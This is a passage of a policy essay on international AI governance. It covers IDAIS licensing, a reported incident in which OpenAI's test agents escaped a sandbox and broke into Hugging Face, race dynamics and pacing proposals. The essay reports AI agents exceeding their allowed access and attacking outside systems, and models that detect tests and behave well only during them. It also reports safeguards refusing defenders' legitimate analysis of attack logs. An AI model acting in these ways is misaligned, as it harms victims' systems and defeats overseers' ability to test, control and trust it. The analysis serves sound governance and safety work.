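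Prominent Chinese and Western scientists have worked out the procedure in more detail at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens these meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War helped prepare for nuclear treaties. The first meeting, in Oxford in 2023, appears to have produced the statement in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The statement called on developers to satisfy regulators before release and, for the most advanced models, during training.

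Scientists at the next meeting, in Beijing in 2024, proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power or deceive their creators, and systems that enable cyberattacks or the building of weapons of mass destruction. A licence based on these lines would therefore cover misuse as well as loss of control. Senior Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing expressed enthusiasm, but this did not commit them to anything.

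Later that year a meeting in Venice described how a government could check a developer's claims. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) amounts to the following steps:

1. Experts agree on the red lines, and set lower "early-warning" levels of capability that suggest a model is getting close to one.
2. A model below those levels needs only limited testing.
3. For a model above them, the developer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Outside auditors get access to the developer's staff, systems and records.
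4. Independent experts decide whether the case is good enough for the developer to train the model further or release it.
5. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks shut the model down if someone runs it in conditions that the safety case didn't cover.

Most AI development would carry on much as before under this plan, and a developer with a dangerous model could continue as soon as it had a convincing case. The plan also requires less agreement between governments, because national authorities would make the decisions. An international body would bring them together and ensure that each adopted minimum measures, such as registering models. Later it could help enforce the rules, such as by making market access depend on compliance. However, each government would be judging its own companies, whose success it might see as a matter of national security. The statement's proposed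 remedies are independent experts and, eventually, methods for states to check one another's claims.

Licensing depends on developers being able to produce good evidence that a particular system is safe, even if nobody has solved alignment in general. But the scientists in Venice wrote that the science needed to control very advanced AI did not yet exist, and they asked for research funding that would grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development.

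The Venice statement calls for safety cases with a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Engineers can do something like this for a reactor because they have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI agent will defy its instructions in unfamiliar situations. Testing can reveal dangers, but the statement says it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Testing may reveal even less as models improve, because a model that can detect a test may behave well only during tests. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports early signs of deception and situational awareness in some leading models.

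In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong suggests that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere agree on what evidence to demand and how outsiders could check it without seeing weights or trade secrets. Dong doesn't expect this to remove politics from the decision. But a shared standard would make it harder for a government to accept a local company's weak case, because foreign scientists could recognise it as weak.

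Bengio hopes to supply part of the missing science. He founded LawZero, a non-profit with CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero aims to train AI systems to be honest. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that honesty would be enough to make them safe and would mainly require a different training objective. In January 2026 he said that this research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Critics doubt that the method would be that reliable in practice and warn that it could arrive too late to matter. A regulator would also need a way to confirm a system's honesty besides asking it, since a dishonest system could give the same answers.

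Until some such method works, a strict licensing authority would have to refuse the most capable systems. Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the leading companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit. If he is right, none of them could get a licence today for a system above the danger level, so licensing would begin as a halt on such systems. This halt would lack the chip inventories and research bans that Scher and colleagues consider necessary, so a developer could move to a country that didn't require a licence. The authority could avoid a halt by accepting weaker evidence, but then a licence would no longer mean that anyone had shown the system to be safe.

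## The case that protection against misuse is enough

A halt, a joint laboratory and a strict licence would each put the leading AI developers under outside control. Some people think an international body could leave those developers alone and concentrate on terrorists, criminals and hostile governments. Four arguments support this view, but few people hold all four, and several who make one of them would reject the conclusion.

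### Doubts about rogue AI

One argument is that AI systems act for people, so what people call rogue AI is really human carelessness. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, leans this way even though OpenAI's agents attacked his company. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he warned the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that describing AI in human terms or with science-fiction images could increase public fear, and that such stories should not drive decisions. He saw a bigger danger in the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

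Tucker and colleagues object to the UN panel's brief on similar grounds. They single out a passage that describes the agents as "willingly" risking their own reward for the good of the group. They also question the panel's choice of case, arguing that an incident involving agents made a familiar failure of secure design look like a new class of risk.

Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* traces the same tendency through official definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives", which doesn't mention humans. The newer wording may simply be more accurate, though, since nobody at OpenAI gave its agents the objective of breaking into Hugging Face.

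These critics are right that the company is responsible. But something can escape without having a motive, as water did in an English case of the 1860s. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine, and the judges held the owner liable for the natural consequences of the escape. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers the rule's relevance to AI systems that get out of their test environments.

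The argument is also awkward for anyone who wants an agency to deal only with misuse, because carelessness isn't misuse. An agency that looked for people with harmful intentions would have had no reason to visit OpenAI, whose staff had none. If carelessness is the real problem, somebody has to check that developers are careful. Delangue wants stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, including a duty to share the full record of what an agent did. Tucker and colleagues want to hold companies liable, so neither proposal is limited to protection against misuse.

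### *AI as Normal Technology*

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more developed reason to doubt loss of control. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations take a long time to reorganise around a new tool. Factories, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors.

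Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. People decide how much power to give a system, and a business won't trust one with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Engineers also have ways to control a system that don't depend on its goals, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and think building policy around it is a mistake.

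The July break-in is some evidence against part of this account, because the agents gained access that nobody had chosen to give them. It also supports another part, because OpenAI neglected most of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

However, their essay also opposes nonproliferation, so it gives supporters of a misuse agency little help. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on who may have powerful AI will become harder to enforce as it gets cheaper to build. They also think the restrictions would leave the world dependent on a few developers, so that one flaw or break-in could affect everybody. They prefer to place defences where attacks arrive. A model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email filter can examine the message, its sender and its links. Their approach, which they call resilience, also includes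 incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Supporters of a misuse agency who cite the essay to argue against focusing on loss of control have to explain why Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about restricting chips and model weights.

### Whether misuse controls also stop accidents

The second argument is that an agency designed to prevent misuse would also protect against loss of control. Secure weights, monitored chips and strong cyber defences should work whether the attacker is human or an AI. The argument is attractive because governments wouldn't have to agree on how likely loss of control is.

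The attack on Hugging Face allows a rough test of misuse controls. The table lists six of them, with a judgement on whether each would have prevented the break-in, detected it or limited the harm.

| Control | Prevented it? | Detected it? | Limited the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export limits | No | No | No |
| Customer checks | No | Perhaps, by an outside service the agents used | Perhaps, if that service had acted |
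| Weight security | Only if it had also closed the route to the internet | Perhaps | Partly, because OpenAI could still stop the models |
| Refusal training | Probably, if OpenAI had left all its public safeguards on | No | No, and refusals hampered the defenders |
| Sanctions | No | No | No |
| Victims' defences | No | Yes | Yes, but only at Hugging Face |

Export limits keep chips and models from foreign rivals, but in this incident an American company was testing its own models. According to the legal site Lawfare, OpenAI had already delayed the release of one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the US government's request. The delay kept the model from the public for a while, but it didn't make OpenAI's internal tests any safer. Besides, OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally.

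For the same reason, OpenAI had no customer to check. But the agents did use other people's computers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates their first known command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) to 9 July, two days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. Whoever ran that sandbox might have noticed a strange user.

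The result for weight security is mixed. Nobody stole the weights, and guarding them doesn't by itself stop a developer's agents from using the internet to attack someone else. But a developer that takes serious precautions against spies also restricts what can leave its network, and such restrictions might have kept the agents inside it. This is the best support in the table for the second argument.

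Refusals are harder to assess, because OpenAI had left many safeguards off for the tests. The models were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software, so the full set of safeguards would probably have prevented the break-in, though refusal training alone might not have. A developer still has to run some tests without safeguards if it wants to know what a thief could do with the weights.

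Meanwhile, refusals hindered the defenders. Mishcon's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's staff sent records of the attack to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*, reports that the company turned to Nvidia's version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai is one of the six companies that the US security agencies accused of distillation that same month. If nonproliferation had kept such models out of circulation, Hugging Face would have needed another tool in the middle of an attack. Developers could reduce this problem by vetting defenders in advance and giving them fuller access.

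Sanctions, like criminal penalties, deter people who choose to do something forbidden. The blogger seldo argues in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that American hacking law left nobody to charge, because every version of the offence that might apply requires intentional access, OpenAI didn't intend the access, and a model can't be a defendant.

Hugging Face's own defences did the most good. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to pick out real threats from its routine security alerts, and that this system flagged the attack. The company then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from its full log. But a victim can protect only its own systems, and the intruders continued inside OpenAI for six more days. Other victims may also be less alert, as the first two that Anthropic contacted were.

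On this evidence, the second argument is only partly right. Export limits, customer checks and sanctions mostly separate trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones, so they did little here because OpenAI was trusted. Measures that restrict or monitor a running system did better, whatever their original purpose. A single accident can't show which danger is greater. If a criminal gang had stolen the same model and used it to attack Hugging Face, several answers in the table would be more favourable to misuse controls.

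### Ordinary security as the sceptics' best reply

The table leaves out ordinary security inside OpenAI, and sceptics can reply that this alone would have stopped the attack. Security professionals largely agree. *The five-day gap*, an article for law firms, quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits calling the incident a containment failure with the safeties off, and Jake Williams calling it a massive control failure. The title of IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives much the same verdict. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also drew this lesson before turning to its graver concerns about training.

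The reply is probably right about July. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in shared software, which OpenAI couldn't have patched in advance. But careful engineers assume that any barrier may fail, so they add a second one and watch for intruders. OpenAI had a warning in May and still left its monitoring off in July.

It is less clear that companies will take these precautions without an outside check. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during tests, so at least three leading developers had let this happen. The precautions may also become less effective. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, said that practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity "may not be enough" as agents become more capable and harder to monitor (Wright 2026, *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*). This is a forecast,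 and what happened in July can't confirm it because OpenAI's precautions were so weak.

If ordinary security is enough, an international body would have to make sure that leading developers practise it. An agency concerned only with theft could send inspectors to check whether a spy could break in, and with little extra work they could also check whether an AI system could escape. For either check, they would be working inside the laboratories of the most powerful countries.

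### What states will accept

The third argument is that states will accept rules against their enemies but won't let foreigners restrict their own laboratories, so a misuse agency is the only one that could exist. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts part of this reasoning. He told the Security Council that governments could begin with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. But he also wanted common standards for testing models for both misuse and loss of control.

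At first sight, the US government's record supports the argument. In September 2025, President Trump offered to lead the effort to verify the ban on biological weapons. That same week, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, an American representative told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The representative also called fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress.

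The United States has repeated this position ever since. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that AI couldn't lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). A day later, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for safeguards. Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be…*, 2026).

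These statements, however, reject global governance of AI in general, with no exception for a misuse agency. American diplomats have also questioned binding language in the talks on biological weapons. The United States has restricted other countries' access to chips, but under its own law. Its behaviour is better evidence that it dislikes international bodies than that it would join one devoted to preventing misuse.

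Other governments don't fit the argument very well either. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN. That is much vaguer than agreeing to inspections, and ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes China's ambassador mainly on every country's right to choose its own technology. Before Xi Jinping's 2026 visit to Washington, the US Treasury secretary said the US and China had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. These notifications could cover accidents in their own laboratories, so the two countries may accept some modest measures against loss of control.

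The third argument is also about what governments will sign rather than what would keep people safe. If it is correct, it gives governments a good reason to start with misuse, but it doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

### Leaving accidents to companies and national law

The fourth argument fills this gap by leaving accidents to the companies that cause them and the countries where they operate. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that the United States would watch AI through the Department of Justice, and that he has argued the country needs no new AI-specific regulation. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, distrusts the companies' requests for rules. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of stoking fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. Tucker and colleagues also suspect the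 companies of exaggerating their models' powers, but they would make the companies pay for harm.

Existing law already covers some harms that nobody intended. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that European and British data protection law applies to accidental as well as unlawful breaches, so an attack with no human attacker can still require a report. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that governing the most advanced AI is largely left to tort law because there is so little regulation before release. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, and a victim who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove that the company meant any harm. The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine, doesn't even require negligence by the owner,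 although English courts have since confined it mostly to isolated escapes from land.

Governments can also act quickly under existing powers. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. According to Lawfare, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein considers these controls a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems.

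All this could work for accidents about as serious as the one in July. Hugging Face knows who broke in, and OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage. Tucker and colleagues quote the UN panel's doubts about harder cases, in which victims might struggle to prove what caused their losses, or the losses might be too large for one company to cover. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, so it doesn't help if people can't recover from it.

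National law also works less well when the victim is abroad. In September, Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June. Australia can complain or sue, but it can't inspect OpenAI's laboratories in the United States. It depends on American officials to do that, who also want American companies to stay ahead of China's. The victim also has to notice the intrusion before it can respond. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

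### Evidence that would favour each side

Sceptics would have a much stronger case if more capable agents stayed inside well-isolated environments for several years while outside security experts looked for ways out. Their case would also gain support if investigators kept tracing new incidents to companies skipping routine precautions, and if lawsuits and insurance premiums then led companies to take those precautions. A major attack by criminals using a stolen model, while accidents stayed minor, would strengthen the case for putting misuse first.

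The most damaging evidence against this case would be an AI agent escaping from an environment that independent experts had approved beforehand, because nobody could blame an obvious lapse. Other evidence against it would be an agent that behaved well throughout its tests but broke the rules once in use, or an accident that did more damage than the company could pay for.

A few years without known escapes would be harder to interpret, because companies might have prevented them or merely failed to notice them. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Without these, sceptics could classify each new case as a security lapse while their opponents called it a loss of control. Delangue disagrees with Bengio about how to talk about the danger, but his proposal to make companies share their agents' full records would help outsiders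 judge which description was right.

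## Reckless racing between states as a third kind of danger

A state races recklessly when it develops AI faster than anyone can make it safe because a rival might get there first. It doesn't intend the harm that may follow, so this isn't misuse. For example, a government might tell its laboratories to skip safety tests because a rival country is about to build a more powerful AI system. If people then lose control of its own system, the harm may look like any other accident, but the government knew about the danger and accepted it. An inspector looking for hostile plans would find none, and better engineers wouldn't help much if their government gave them no time.

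*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused a system or a system malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed also looking at "structure", the circumstances and incentives that push people towards risky choices. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether the danger would have been about the same if a single person or company had behaved better. If so, the incentives probably need to change.

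Their main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned those brakes off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

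A legislature or regulator can change such incentives for every company in a country at once, but no authority can do this for countries themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". He knew the weapons might cause accidents, but also that American caution wouldn't slow other countries down.

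Structural risk is broader than reckless racing. For example, AI might help one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles, which could tempt both to strike first in a crisis even if every AI system worked as intended. The rest of this section is about the race to build AI.

### Blame without intent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who cause harm without meaning to. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law of many US states, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A government that overrules its own scientists' warnings resembles such a person. A negligent person should have noticed the risk but didn't, much like a government that never asked its scientists.

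Governments would mostly argue about the word "unjustifiable". They could say that falling behind would be worse than a small chance of disaster. Surgeons also take substantial risks, but their patients consent and stand to benefit. In an AI race, much of the risk falls on people in other countries who have no say in it.

Researchers disagree about what to call this kind of harm. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one participant took the post to mean that negligent but unintended disasters may make up most of the danger. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. That is a good reason to use "structural" carefully, since competition can explain why a government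 took a risk without excusing it.

International law also has a rule that doesn't depend on intent. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and trees in the United States. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury of this kind in another state, and it set limits on the smelter's emissions. The International Court of Justice has since described preventing environmental harm across borders as a duty of due diligence, so a state must take reasonable precautions but doesn't have to guarantee that no harm occurs.

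No court has settled whether this duty covers AI. It would fit reckless racing well, because a court would examine a government's precautions rather than its intentions. But Canada had agreed to arbitrate the smelter case, whereas neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The smelter case also began after the damage, which would be too late for the worst AI disasters.

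### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition can make teams give up safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

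The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. With two teams, the result depends on what they know:

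- If neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of *µ*/2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(1 + *e*).
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses its lead divided by *e*.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions.

Suppose that *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, and that the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the teams know neither capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If they know both, the stronger team sees that it leads by only 0.3 and cuts its safety level to 0.3, just low enough that the other team couldn't overtake it even by abandoning every precaution, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

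Those figures are for one pair of capabilities. The table gives the overall chance of disaster across all possible pairs, with *µ* still at 2.

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

Knowing more about the race makes it more dangerous here, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But sometimes knowing more lowers the risk. If *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is only 1, so that cutting corners matters more relative to skill, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they also know each other's. Having no information about capabilities, including their own, is never more dangerous than either.

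The risk also depends on the number of teams. With an enmity of 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing the enmity between them, for example through joint projects.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for the United States and China. The model also assumes that teams know how dangerous their choices are, but a real government might underestimate the danger and take even fewer precautions. On the other hand, some safety work makes a product more useful, so it doesn't always slow a developer down as much as the model assumes.

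The model's result about information suggests that if an international body's inspectors reveal that two countries are nearly level, and nothing else restrains them, both may speed up. But countries are unlikely to keep to a limit unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder such agreements. It would presumably be safer for countries to agree on the limit first, and then have inspectors report whether each country is within it rather than who is ahead.

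### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a way to restrain the superpowers without any such agreement. The paper calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that a country close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it in a way that may harm them too. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as bombing data centres if necessary. A government that expected this would have little reason to rush for superintelligence. They thought the superpowers already deterred each other in this way. To make this deterrence more stable, they recommended that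 governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and use inspections.

This form of deterrence doesn't require anyone to prove what a government intends. But it requires a country to act before its rival finishes developing an AI system, whereas nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to retaliate after a visible attack. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that countries can't observe one another's progress well enough to do this. They might attack an ordinary data centre by mistake, or wait until it was too late. They could also have little time to act if AI speeds up its own development. Destroying a data centre also wouldn't destroy copies of the model weights stored elsewhere.

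Fear of sabotage might also make governments hide their projects, making the projects even harder to observe. Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that described how Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed that American companies were nearing human-level AI. This scenario is not a prediction, but it shows how the threat of sabotage could start a war.

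The threat of sabotage does little to make developers more careful before they reach the point where a rival would attack. It could even make them less careful if it increased enmity between rivals, which raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also allows sabotage as a last resort, but it first sets a limit that both sides know they must not cross.

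### Agreeing to go more slowly

Rivals could instead agree on a pace. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

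The letter's signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying they didn't want a pause. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than that summer's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too mild, partly because he doubts that security measures could contain a superintelligent system.

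By one count, the letter's signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Among them were Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. The letter is good evidence that some of the people in the race feel unable to leave it, though it can't show how large the danger is.

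Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none raced. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, disagrees. He thinks the danger is now so great that a company should stop even if its rivals carry on, and that stopping would make it easier for them to stop too. The disagreement is about the size of the risk. A developer that thinks its next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe may still prefer to race, but at 50% winning would hardly be worth it.

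Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the letter, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it is time to slow down, for two reasons. AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, he says, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now would give researchers time to study models that do deceive and cheat.

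His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

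In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI improving itself. A company would have to wait before using a new leading model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even if training took no time, that wait would allow only about four to six generations of models a year, each helping to build the next.

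Anthropic has adopted a wait of just 14 days, which would allow about 26 generations a year. It may lengthen the wait, but the gap between its proposal and its practice suggests how much competition limits what one company will do alone. Still, Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which it says freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A company can evidently delay somewhat on its own and use the time productively, though fixing security problems is easier than solving alignment.

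### Who would gain from a slower race

David Sacks has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Dave Karpf has a similar suspicion but wants more regulation, not less. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but doesn't think the industry should design its own rules.

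A limit on everyone's progress could protect whoever is ahead when it starts, but a waiting period would also stop the leader from using its best model to pull further ahead. Anthropic's interest in the plan is a good reason for somebody else to write the details, but it isn't evidence about whether a slower pace would be safer.

The fear that China will take the lead is harder to answer. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. If those projects got ahead, he expects they would take the risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if no disaster followed, he fears China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

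Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of the argument vague. A country might have the best model for a month without gaining any military advantage. Drones also need factories, minerals and trained engineers. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh these limits.

Amodei's rule is also risky in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A leader that slows down by exactly the size of its lead is doing what the model's leader does when both teams know everything and enmity is 1. That was the most dangerous case in the table, with a 42% chance of disaster, because the lead is often too small to allow full precautions. Coordination among democracies would reduce the number of competitors, which usually helps, but only the third step could remove the pressure from China.

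Amodei would pursue this step while keeping export controls on China. The controls may lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time for safety work. They also give China a reason to suspect that a slower pace is another way to hold it back. China would be more likely to accept a limit that bound American companies just as tightly and that Chinese experts could check.

Bengio regards the race between countries as a choice, not a necessity. He is right about the United States and China together, but either of them alone has less of a choice, at least until its leaders believe that their own system is more likely to cause a disaster than to win them an advantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that rivals have restrained dangerous technologies before, as the superpowers did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles until the United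 States withdrew in 2002.

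## How published proposals divide the two tasks

The most detailed proposals for an international AI body usually name both misuse and loss of control and assign them to the same organisation. They differ more on whom inspectors should visit and what should happen after a breach.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions. They used seven models, based on what an institution would do:

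- Scientific consensus: experts assess the evidence, as the UN's climate panel does.
- Political consensus: governments discuss a problem and settle on norms, as the G20 does.
- Coordination of regulation: a body helps countries to adopt similar rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety.
- Enforcement: a body stops people from making, spreading or recklessly using something dangerous. The IAEA's nuclear inspections are the usual example.
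- Emergency response: a body gives early warning of a crisis and coordinates the reaction.
- Joint research: countries pool money and scientists, as they do at CERN.
- Sharing of benefits: a body helps poorer countries to get a technology, as Gavi does with vaccines.

Each of these models could apply to either danger. Inspectors under the enforcement model, for example, could look for a secret weapons programme or for a company that runs careless tests, and which of the two a proposal would be good at finding depends on its details.

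### Four institutions with different jobs

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide the work by function. The eleven researchers, who include Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describe four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the opportunities and risks. The UN's scientific panel now does much of this job.
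- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments to apply them and possibly check that they do.
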